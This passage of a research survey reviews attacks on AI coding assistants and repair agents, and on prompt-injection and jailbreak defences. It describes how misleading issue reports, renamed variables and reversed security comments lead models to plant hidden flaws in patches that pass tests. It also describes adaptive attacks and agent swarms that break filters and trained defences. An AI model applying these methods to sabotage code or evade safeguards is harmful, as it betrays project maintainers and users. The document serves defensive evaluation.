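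Trying renames without using the model's confidence worked almost as well, and was usually only a few points behind on the open models. It was the only method available for Claude, which doesn't provide token probabilities. The small gap suggests that models are generally sensitive to names. If so, a colleague's innocent rename could sometimes cause the same harm.

Štorek and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot. When they renamed one variable in a web project, Copilot wrote a database query that was open to SQL injection instead of the safe one it had written before. The attack worked consistently over several sessions, even when the variable was in another file. GitHub has since fixed this case. This hand-picked example shows that such an attack was possible on a real product, but not how often an attacker could find another.

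The flaws that Štorek and colleagues closely examined came from missing code, such as a check on the visitor's input. A reviewer is less likely to notice a missing line than a suspicious one.

### Models trained to write secure code

Several research groups have tried to make models generate more secure code. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder trains it on examples of secure code, and PromSec repeatedly repairs code and rewrites the request until an analyser finds no more flaws.

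Their simplest attack reverses the security advice in comments, so that a reminder to check the input becomes advice not to check it. The attacker must control the comments or other descriptions that the model receives. By the measures each method's developers had used, the attack lowered SVEN's rate of secure code by about 13 percentage points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 80.6%. PromSec's rate seemed to rise, from 88% to 95%.

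Those measures don't check whether the code works, so Tessa and colleagues ran all three methods on the same tasks, with tests for both function and security. The table compares the test results with CodeQL's.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL, no attack | Working and secure in tests, no attack | Secure according to CodeQL, under attack | Working and secure in tests, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
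| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 61.0% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 71.8% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 99.4% | 3.1% |

The attack on PromSec hardly shows in CodeQL's rates, although three quarters of PromSec's good code disappeared. Under attack, 70.8% of PromSec's output did not work, and code that does nothing useful often has no flaw for an analyser to find. PromSec is especially prone to producing such code because its repair process can clear an analyser's warnings by deleting the flagged code.

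Tessa and colleagues also report "consensus" rates of 9.3% to 17.6% under attack, for code that passes these tests and every other check. Code that passes all the checks can't be more common than code that passes one of them, so these rates must contain an error or have been calculated by a different rule from the one described. The rates in the table are safer to use.

Even without an attack, at most 13.3% of the code was both working and secure, partly because the underlying models are weak by current standards. One of the models that SVEN steers solved only 14.0% of a standard set of programming tasks on the first try without SVEN, and 11.7% with it. The experiment shows that a defence can score well in a security test by producing unusable code, though the same training might affect a current model differently.

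### Screening requests and completions

An assistant can also look for signs of an attack before the model writes anything. Jenko and colleagues tested several such defences against INSEC. Adding a comment that asked for secure code reduced the share of flawed completions from 76% to 62%, still far above the 22% baseline, even though the attacker had not adapted to this defence. Removing unusual characters didn't help once the attacker ran the search without them. Removing every comment would also remove INSEC's, but it reduced the share of working completions to 89.6% of its normal level, about as much as the attack does.

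Jenko and colleagues also tried rejecting requests to which a language model assigned a low probability. A threshold that caught over 89% of attacked requests reduced working completions for honest users to less than 30% of normal, and one that blocked no honest requests caught no attacks. INSEC's one obvious weakness is that it adds the same strange comment to every request. Jenko and colleagues suggest alerting the user when a piece of text recurs unusually often, but they did not test this, and an attacker could rotate among several comments.

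Del Orbe and colleagues report better results for a detector that checks both the request and the generated code. It looks for phrases typical of planted instructions, then uses static analysis and compares the code with a version written without the suspicious context. It caught 89.1% of attacks, raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless items, and added an average delay of about half a second. The test set had 560 items in all, so the 0.3% is at most one or two false alarms.

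The test items also came from the same set of trials as the examples used to tune the detector, so an attacker who avoided the familiar phrases might evade detection much more often. Even if both rates held in practice, most alarms could be false. If 10 of every 10,000 requests contained an attack, the detector would catch about 9 of them and raise about 30 false alarms.

Munir and colleagues tested three ways of checking the finished code, and all three missed many flaws. The table shows the share of flawed completions each caught. The other detectors' results determined which completions counted as flawed.

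| Check on the finished code | Flawed completions caught |
|---|---|
| Bandit, a static analysis tool | 20.7% |
| Static analysis that follows the visitor's input through the program | 31.4% |
| LLM judge (Phi-3) | 67.9% |
| All three together | 74.5% |

On average, about 85% of the attacked completions had flaws. If the three checks together missed 25.5% of those, about 22% of all attacked completions would be flawed and still get through. Phi-3 is a small model, so a stronger judge might catch more. No person verified the labels for this comparison, and the table doesn't show how much harmless code the checks would block.

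CodeQL did much better in the INSEC tests because the researchers knew which flaw to look for in each task. A company screening ordinary code doesn't know this in advance, so it has to search for many kinds of flaw at once. This produces more false alarms, and programmers may start to ignore them. Missing checks like those XOXO causes are even harder to detect, since an analyser has to determine that the program needed the check.

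### Ranking instructions by their source

Munir and colleagues argue that a lasting defence has to work before the model writes the code. They recommend, but did not test, training methods such as the instruction hierarchy and StruQ. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to prioritise instructions from more trusted sources, while StruQ trains it to treat the request and outside material as separate channels. None of these experiments measures how much such training would reduce insecure completions.

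It would probably help most against an explicit instruction in a file that the assistant knows came from outside. The assistant can easily miss that code came from outside, because a snippet that a programmer pastes from a forum looks like the programmer's own work.

The same training would do little against INSEC, because its comment is part of the programmer's own request and would be trusted as much as the programmer. Renamed variables and planted code samples contain no instruction for the model to rank by trust. To resist either, a model would have to write secure code regardless of the surrounding code. In the 2026 baselines, current models often fail to do this even when nobody has tampered with the context.

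## Experiments on agents that repair software from issue reports

A repair agent can fix a bug on its own, whereas a coding assistant suggests code that a programmer can read before using. After someone reports a bug on a project's public page, the agent, a language model with access to the project's files, reads the report, tries to reproduce the bug, edits the code and runs the tests. It then submits its changes, called a patch. A maintainer may read the patch before adopting it, but some projects automatically accept any patch that passes the tests.

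Anyone who can file a report can therefore influence the code. Przymus, Happe and Cito point out in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) that requiring an account doesn't prevent this, because attackers can create fake identities.

Passing the tests shows only that the software gives the expected results for the inputs tested. If a patch fixes the bug but also adds a dangerous function that runs only on an unusual input, it can still pass every test. Security tests can also miss flaws. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks that required repairing known security flaws, but each task tested the repair against only one example attack. A patch could therefore pass by blocking that example and leaving the flaw in place.

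### Flawed patches without an attacker

Most of the experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects with tests for each repair. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) examined patches that four models wrote from the original, honest reports. Of the patches that passed the tests, 4.3% to 6.0% contained a security flaw.

The baseline rate of insecure code is much higher on tasks chosen for their security risks. On SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests 93.0% of the time but the security tests only 28.5%, according to *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026).

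Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent programs, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security tasks. In 170 of 1,030 runs (16.5%), the code passed the functional checks but had a flaw that the researchers confirmed by hand. Almost half of these flaws were missing protections. Some of the programs had a second model review the code, and it failed to stop the confirmed flaws. This doesn't show how often such reviewers fail, because the count leaves out any flaw that a reviewer caught and the agent then fixed.

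The baseline also depends heavily on how flawed patches are identified. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), three static analysis tools raised 1,057 warnings about patches from SWE-agent, a widely used repair agent, but only 54 remained after a majority vote among the tools. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) puts patches flagged only by static analysis in a separate category, "correct but suspicious".

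### Reports that ask for a harmful change

Przymus and colleagues tested the most direct attack, which is to describe a harmful change as a bug fix. A small open model wrote 51 reports for private copies of five well-known Python projects. Fourteen of the reports were requests to remove an earlier security fix, 14 were requests for insecure new code, and 10 were requests for test code that could leak secrets from the project's testing system. The other 13 only wasted time and computing power. SWE-agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a patch for every report.

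Two security experts judged that 46 of the 51 patches (90.2%) did what the attacker wanted. Excluding the time-wasting reports, the rate was 33 of 38 (87%). The projects' own tests gave some protection, since 11 of these 38 patches failed them outright, including half of those that removed a security fix. But 24 caused no new test failures. An average report cost about $0.0003 to write and about $0.87 for the agent to process.

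A maintainer who checked one of these reports might find that it described no real bug, or that the reported behavior was a deliberate security measure. Later attacks avoid this problem by starting from a real bug.

### A real bug with something added

*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) presents SWExploit, which rewrites an honest report so that the agent repairs the bug but also adds a flaw. It first looks for a function that the program already runs and that could pass an attacker's input to the planted code. A language model then adds false technical details to the report, suggesting that the repair needs an extra branch there. The branch runs only on an input that the tests don't contain. The attacker submits the report, checks whether the patch contains and calls the planted code, and revises the report up to ten times.

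Chen and colleagues tested 12 pairings of agent and model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs. They report that 71% to 91% of the working patches contained a flaw, but the agents repaired fewer than half of the bugs. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all bugs for which the agent produced a working patch with a flaw. The table shows five of the 12 pairings.

| Agent and model | Bugs repaired under attack | Correct patches with the flaw | All tasks with both |
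|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 75% | 13% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 80% | 33% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 78% | 37% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 91% | 10% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 45% | 87% | 39% |

The headline figure of 91% therefore comes from one of the least successful attacks overall, because Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely repaired anything.

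The results also depend on how a flaw is defined. Chen and colleagues counted a patch as flawed if Bandit, a static analysis tool, flagged it and other code called the flawed function. A project that ran Bandit itself would presumably have received a warning about these patches, though possibly among many false ones. The researchers also ran the patched software and managed to trigger the planted code in 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the pairing. These rates are lower bounds because they tried only a limited set of inputs.

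The attack depends on finding the right place for the flaw. In a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, skipping that step cut the share of correct patches that contained a flaw from 80% to zero. Without the repeated revisions, the share was still 63%, so an attacker who never sees the agent's patches could do considerable damage.

Peng and colleagues tested an attacker who gets only one try. To each issue report, they added a paragraph of ordinary-sounding programming advice meant to induce one of four types of flaw. On average, 9.7% to 14.7% of attempts succeeded, depending on the agent. Attempts succeeded much more often when the advice was to log extra information for debugging, which can expose private data. These attempts succeeded 40.7% of the time on GPT-5 Mini with the agent OpenHands. Programmers often want more detailed logs, so the request looks fairly ordinary.

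Peng and colleagues also forced an agent's intermediate steps to match a recording of an honest repair. With the model Kimi-K2, the debugging attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% without this constraint. The misleading report was still in the model's context when it wrote the patch, so checking those steps would not have revealed the attack.

### 750 reports and three models

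The largest test is SWEADV, from *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It pairs each of 150 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, with five misleading reports, one for each type of flaw: running commands, loading unsafe data, writing files to the wrong place, using up computing power, and protecting sensitive values with weak hashing. Unlike SWExploit, it uses the same reports against every model.

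An attack succeeds only if the patch passes the project's tests and also contains the intended flaw, connected to the repaired code. If $p^*$ is the patch and $R$ the project, the criterion is

$$V_a(R,p^*)=\text{true}\quad\text{and}\quad T(R,p^*)=\text{true}$$

where $V_a$ checks for flaw type $a$ and $T$ runs the tests. A dangerous function that nothing calls doesn't count. Trad and colleagues also ran patched programs to confirm that the planted code could be triggered.

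| Model | Flaw planted and connected | Tests passed | Product of the two | Both observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 81.7% | 63.5% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.2% | 72.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 76.3% | 64.1% | 48.9% | 48.5% |

The last two columns would match if planting a flaw had no effect on whether the repair worked, and they differ by less than one percentage point. For GPT-5-Mini, 81.7% of all patches had the flaw, compared with 82.7% of those that passed the tests (52.5 of every 63.5). In aggregate, knowing that a patch had passed would have given a maintainer almost no information about whether it was safe.

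GPT-5-Mini repaired 55.3% of the bugs when given the original reports, and more when given the misleading ones. Trad and colleagues suggest that the extra technical detail helped it find the real bug.

### How far the 50% can be trusted

Trad and colleagues kept a report only after it had misled a stand-in agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the stand-in didn't introduce the flaw, the model writing the report received feedback and tried again. The rates of 48.5% to 54.0% therefore measure how well a successful attack transfers to other models, and a report written once without testing would probably succeed less often. But an attacker could run the same tests on a copy of a public project, so the selection is not unrealistic.

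The researchers also had an advantage over a real attacker, because they used the developers' own fix to choose which function the report would connect to the flaw. No such fix exists while a bug is still open, although error messages often point to the right function.

A more serious limitation is that the planted functions take their dangerous input from environment variables, which are settings on the machine where the software runs. An outsider usually can't change these settings on someone else's server, so many of the planted flaws would be useful only to an attacker who already had some access. The share of patches that a stranger could exploit is therefore probably well below 50%.

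SWEADV's advantage over SWExploit is also uncertain. Trad and colleagues reran SWExploit on 100 bugs and found success rates of only 18.8% to 26.4%, even though the models repaired about 95% of those bugs. But they had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five types of flaw, because Chen and colleagues had released only the resulting patches. They also left out an important part of SWExploit, revising the reports for each new target.

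Other attacks in this field also did much worse when competing researchers tested them than in their original studies. Chen and colleagues adapted the method of Przymus and colleagues to real bugs and found flaws in at most 7% of the patches, compared with a 90% success rate in the original study. The two studies used different tasks and criteria, and each team had more reason to tune its own attack than a competitor's.

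### Do more capable models resist better?

Trad and colleagues tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the 206 reports that had misled all three other models. It produced a working patch with the flaw 85.4% of the time. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions better.

The test can't establish whether Claude Opus 4.5 is safer than the three other models, because it included only the most effective reports. The 85.4% corresponds to 176 successful attacks. If the model had resisted all of the other 544 reports, its rate on the full set would be 23%, and if it had planted flaws in response to all of them, the rate would be 96%. It could therefore be much safer or much less safe than the others. The results do show that a model this capable will plant flaws in many cases.

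SWExploit's results suggest a simpler reason why more capable models can increase the risk. With mini-SWE-agent, the share of patches that contained the flaw stayed between 77% and 79% across three generations of Claude Sonnet. The share of tasks with a working but flawed patch rose from 13% to 37%, because newer models repaired more bugs. Patches from weak models often fail the tests, which keeps the flaw out of the project.

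### Detecting misleading reports and patches

Trad and colleagues tested detectors before the repair, after it, and with all the evidence combined. They used four language models as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R and a Gemini 3 model. A "guided" judge received a list of suspicious signs, such as invented functions and unsafe handling of input.

| Evidence available to the detector | Average accuracy |
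|---|---|
| Report, judge without guidance | 44.5% |
| Report, guided judge | 62.3% |
| Patch, static analysis | 39.4% |
| Patch and static analysis results, LLM judge | 55.4% |
| Report, patch and static analysis results, LLM judge | 65.9% |

The best judge in the last row, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items were attacks. The paper also gives F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If $A$ is the accuracy, the attacks caught, as a share of all items, are

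$$\mathrm{TP}=\frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

As a guided judge of reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored $A=0.660$ and $F_1=0.745$. These scores imply that 49.7% of the items were attacks it correctly flagged and 16.3% were honest reports it correctly cleared. The other judges also correctly cleared about 16% of the items, which is consistent with a test set of 750 misleading reports and the 150 originals.

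A detector that flagged every report in such a set would be 83% accurate but useless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have caught about 60% of the misleading reports and wrongly flagged about 2% of the honest ones, which is much better than its 66% accuracy suggests. By the same calculation, about 80% of the patches in the table's final row were flawed, and the best judge caught roughly 70% of those with few false alarms.

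But hostile reports are probably rare in practice, so most alarms could still be false, as with the detector that Del Orbe and colleagues tested.

Static analysis did worse. Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of the successful attack patches, and Bandit only 10.4% to 13.2%. Both tools look mainly for known patterns, and Semgrep did best on flaws that use an obviously dangerous command.

Trad and colleagues examined 600 attacks that the combined judges had missed. In 359 of them, the judge had accepted the planted code as part of an ordinary repair or new feature. In another 161, it had looked for an open statement of bad intent. GPT-5.4 sorted the explanations into categories, and the researchers agreed with its choices in 95.4% of the sample they checked. A detector might do better if it had to justify every part of a patch as necessary for the repair, but the experiment did not test this separately.

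Detection depends greatly on how the attacker words the report. On the reports taken from SWExploit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 98.1% accurate when given all the evidence. Those reports share a fixed block of instructions, which probably makes them easier to recognise.

In the earlier test by Przymus and colleagues, ready-made filters for jailbreaks and harmful content caught at most 5 of the 51 reports. The best filter, OpenAI's o4-mini with a short custom instruction, caught 24 and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 genuine reports. GPT-4.1-mini with the same instruction caught 12 and wrongly flagged 34. CodeQL flagged none of the patches.

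A general warning to the repair agent has limited value. When Peng and colleagues told agents to avoid risky code, the debugging attack's success rate on Kimi-K2 fell from 54.2% to 43.3%. The baseline rate without an attack was 0.8%.

### What a human reviewer might catch

SWExploit and SWEADV both assume that a project accepts patches automatically or with little scrutiny. Neither experiment included a maintainer deciding whether to accept a patch, so their rates apply only if review fails to stop the patch.

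Przymus and colleagues come closest to testing whether a person would catch hostile reports. An experienced developer and a security specialist read all the team's reports and found them plausible at first glance. On closer inspection, they thought a person could stop most of the attacks. Reports that would leak secrets were obvious to someone thinking about security, while requests to undo an earlier fix were harder to recognise. But the two experts knew the reports were hostile, which a volunteer working through a long list of bugs would not know.

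Automated review could direct maintainers to the right place. GitHub Copilot made security-related comments on 30 of the 51 patches, but only one of these comments was high-confidence. Przymus and colleagues count all 30 as detections, although a person would still have to read the comments and act on them.

Long patches make review harder. Chen and colleagues report patches averaging 764 lines, with a maximum of 19,702, and argue that maintainers can't reliably check changes of this size. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* describes one non-malicious repair in which OpenHands produced more than 500,000 lines. A maintainer could reasonably reject such a patch unread, or require the agent to submit only the changes needed for the repair. Limiting patches this way would also leave an attacker fewer places to hide a flaw, but none of these studies measured how many flawed patches reviewers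 would then catch.

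## Repeat tests of defences by attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often against attacks that predate it. In a repeat test, other researchers study the published defence and its code, look for a weak point and design an attack that exploits it. A single successful attack is enough, because the defence is supposed to withstand all of them. Repeat tests have overturned most of the claims checked this way, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

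### How a defence can hide its errors

The standard attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, but a defence can remove the gradient and leave the error where it was.

Suppose a classifier takes one brightness value, $x$, and computes the score $f(x)=x-150$. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if not. A photograph of a dog has $x=149$. The gradient is 1, so the attacker knows to raise $x$, and raising it by 2 to 151 produces the wrong answer. The developer then adds a function $g$ that rounds the brightness to the nearest multiple of 20 before the classifier receives it. Now 149 becomes 140, and the score is −10. Slightly brighter or darker values also become 140, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change $x$. But raising $x$ to 151 still works, because $g$ rounds 151 to 160 and the classifier answers "cat".

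Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this by running the whole defence to find the score but ignoring $g$ when they calculate the gradient at a picture $\hat x$:

$$\left.\nabla_x f(g(x))\right|_{x=\hat x}\approx\left.\nabla_x f(x)\right|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The approximation is useful as long as $g$ changes the picture only a little. In the example, it restores the gradient of 1.

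Randomness can also hide the gradient, because a gradient calculated from one random draw may point the wrong way. The attacker then averages the gradient over many draws, as with the 3D-printed turtle. A very long computation can also make the gradient vanish or explode.

A defence is probably hiding its gradient if it stops white-box attacks better than black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The same is true if attacks that take one large step work better than attacks that take many small ones, or if the classifier still gets some pictures right when the attacker may change them without limit.

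One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack. But pictures crafted against a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, a warning sign. The attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

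These signs don't reveal every case, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. A defence may also both hide its gradient and make the classifier somewhat more robust, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that the two effects are difficult to tell apart.

### Repeat tests on image classifiers

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that combining several weak defences gave little more protection than each one alone. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed they could resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven defences completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held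 up.

The original tests had often been weak. The designers of one randomised defence had said that an attack considering many more random draws was "computationally impossible". A later attack averaged over the draws and reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 such defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an ordinary model. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. The researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the 13 are not a random sample, but they reported every defence they chose.

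Many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Readers therefore learn little from a paper's statement that it tested an adaptive attack until they know how well the attack fitted the defence.

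### Repeat tests on language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same approach to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attacks propose an input, score the response and revise the most promising attempts. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

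Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four separate filters each let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and looks for repeated actions. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about it and 95% when the attacker did, so keeping the design secret gave only modest protection.

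*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that another group tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection and bypassed all of them, with success rates above 50%. Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues broke every time, had also failed completely in an earlier repeat test. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), that test needed only three changes to the attack the defence's designers had used.

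But a high success rate against a defended model doesn't show that the defence did nothing. Showing that would require a comparison with the same model undefended. The table shows this comparison for PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PIGuard | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
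| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 71% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 49% | 72% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 61% | 57% | 31% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 96% | 64% | 73% | 38% |

PIGuard lowered the attack's success rate by roughly 30% to 40% of its original level, but it also reduced the useful work completed by a quarter to a half. Tests that use a fixed attack can be misleading. The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence added to this model would have appeared fully effective.

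Nasr and colleagues excluded systems such as CaMeL, which fix the assistant's plan before it reads any outside material. The researchers' attack could not have worked on these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit a limited range of tasks, but they are an important exception to any claim that adaptive attackers break every defence.

### What newer tests found

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks saved from the public prompt-injection contest described earlier now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether new attacks would still work, they had 16 cooperating agents search for planted text that would make a model call an unrelated tool, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows success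 rates with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

| Target | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The best model is much harder to attack, but it still failed in a third of the scenarios. The tests favoured the attacker in two ways. The planted requests were harmless, such as logging someone's pulse, so a model had no reason to refuse them as dangerous. The Gemini models also ran without the protections Google normally places around them.

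In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with malicious goals within 25 tries. In the 2025 tests, which also used 80 scenarios from the same benchmark, the attack on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all of them, and in at least half within 13 tries. The attacks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress in products.

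*AgentDyn* (2026) is more optimistic still, concluding that attacks currently lag behind defences. Its hand-made adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.1% to 5.6% of the time on three recent models, with the lowest rate on GPT-5 Mini. On different tasks, Nasr and colleagues reached 75% against that model with an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario. *AgentDyn*'s low rate is probably due more to the limited effort behind its attacks than to the model's resistance.

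Checks outside the model can do better when the thing to protect is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a program can look for a known secret far more easily than it can judge whether a paragraph is harmful or a function is insecure.

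### Can AI agents break defences by themselves?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. If that were still true, the supply of experts would limit how many defences anyone could break. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could do the experts' work. An agent received the code of an image defence and had to write an attack that cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

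Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time against 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises. The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded against only 11 (21%) of 51 implementations taken from real research projects. Many of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. That agent got 31 of the 51 into a form it could attack, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of a software library.

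The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Assuming six successes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three for OpenAI's o1, each real defence broken cost about $4 with Sonnet and $64 with o1. These figures exclude the researchers' work in building a specialised agent, which was needed because general-purpose agents broke nothing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's agents would probably do better.

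Agents can now also improve attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised white-box attacks that succeeded up to 80% of the time against an open safety model, while existing methods reached at most 50%. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. This doesn't quite contradict the 2020 position, because no single fixed attack works on every defence, but an agent that reads a defence's code can tailor an attack to it.

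The results of these tests depend heavily on the attacker's ability. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker instead of Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker's success rate against Argon within 150 tries fell from 13% to about zero. A defence that passes today may therefore fail the same test next year, unchanged, against a stronger attacker.

### The dispute over attackers' budgets

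Defenders can fairly object that nobody gets unlimited tries at a real service. Providers ban accounts, limit the rate of requests and watch for suspicious patterns, and repeat tests usually leave out these measures. Nasr and colleagues say they studied only whether each defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues went further and argued that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

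That argument is convincing when an attacker has a copy of the model and can work undisturbed, but weaker when the attacker has to use a monitored service. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON reduced the attack's success rate only from 75% to 71%, but the median number of queries before a success rose from 58 to 110. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance of noticing each query, independently of the others, and closes the account as soon as it notices one. The attacker's chance of making 58 queries unnoticed is $0.95^{58}$, or about 5%, and the chance of making 110 is about 0.4%. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how a defence that looks nearly useless in a test without limits could help a great deal alongside monitoring.

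Results from human attackers are mixed on whether defences make attacks harder. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the MELON defence cut the share of submissions that worked on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. On five of six models, however, submissions succeeded more often with a filter called PromptGuard than without it. Each comparison used a single task, and the participants' skill varied widely, so the filter may not have caused the increase.

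Attackers can also avoid a provider's limits by opening more accounts or using transfer attacks. A transfer attack is developed against one model and then used on another, so bans and rate limits offer little protection against it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) took malicious web pages that had reliably fooled one defended agent and tested them on agents that used two other models and the same defences. The pages worked 80% to 97% of the time. These rates cover only pages that had reliably fooled the first agent, but those made up at least 133 of the 180 pages in every case.

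### What a fair evaluation would report

A fair evaluation would specify what the attacker knows and may change, and show how the success rate grows with the number of queries, the money spent and the hours of human work. A reader who runs a monitored service could look at the success rate for low effort, and one who publishes a model's parameters could look at the rate for high effort. Anthropic's bounty results, which include estimates of hours per bypass, come closer to this than a single percentage does.

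The evaluation would also include results for the same model without the defence, and for ordinary work with the defence in place. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence of its own, found that a competing product resisted adaptive attacks largely by rejecting more tool use, including legitimate use.

The evaluation should count an item as broken if any attack breaks it, as AutoAttack does. If one attack breaks half the items and a second breaks the other half, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who uses both breaks every item.

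Success rates also depend on which cases are tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports rates of up to 50% against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small model. These rates come from 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, because running every attack on every case would have cost too much. The rate over all cases could be much lower. The paper also promotes a rival defence.

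Finally, designers should report failed attacks without treating them as proof of safety. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a training method against prompt injection, reports that a published adaptive attack made no progress against most of the models and defences tested. It describes this result as "not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

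## Cases recorded outside the laboratory

Researchers know about every laboratory attack because they made it, but a case outside the laboratory is recorded only if somebody notices it and decides to publish it. It therefore matters how each case came to light.

Spam is the longest-documented case. Early learned filters gave each word a weight and blocked a message if the total was too high. If a message scores 6 and the limit is 5, the sender can get it through by adding two harmless words that score −1 each. By 2004 spammers were padding messages with such "good words", and Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described the weakness that year. John Graham-Cumming showed at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004 that one learned filter could be used to find the words that would defeat another. Around 2007, some spammers were sending text as pictures, with random noise added so that software couldn't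 read the words.

### Phishing pages with altered logos

A phishing page imitates a company's login page to steal passwords. Some detectors compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands, and flag a page that looks like PayPal's but has a different address. To evade them, the attacker needs a page that looks like PayPal's to a person but not to the detector.

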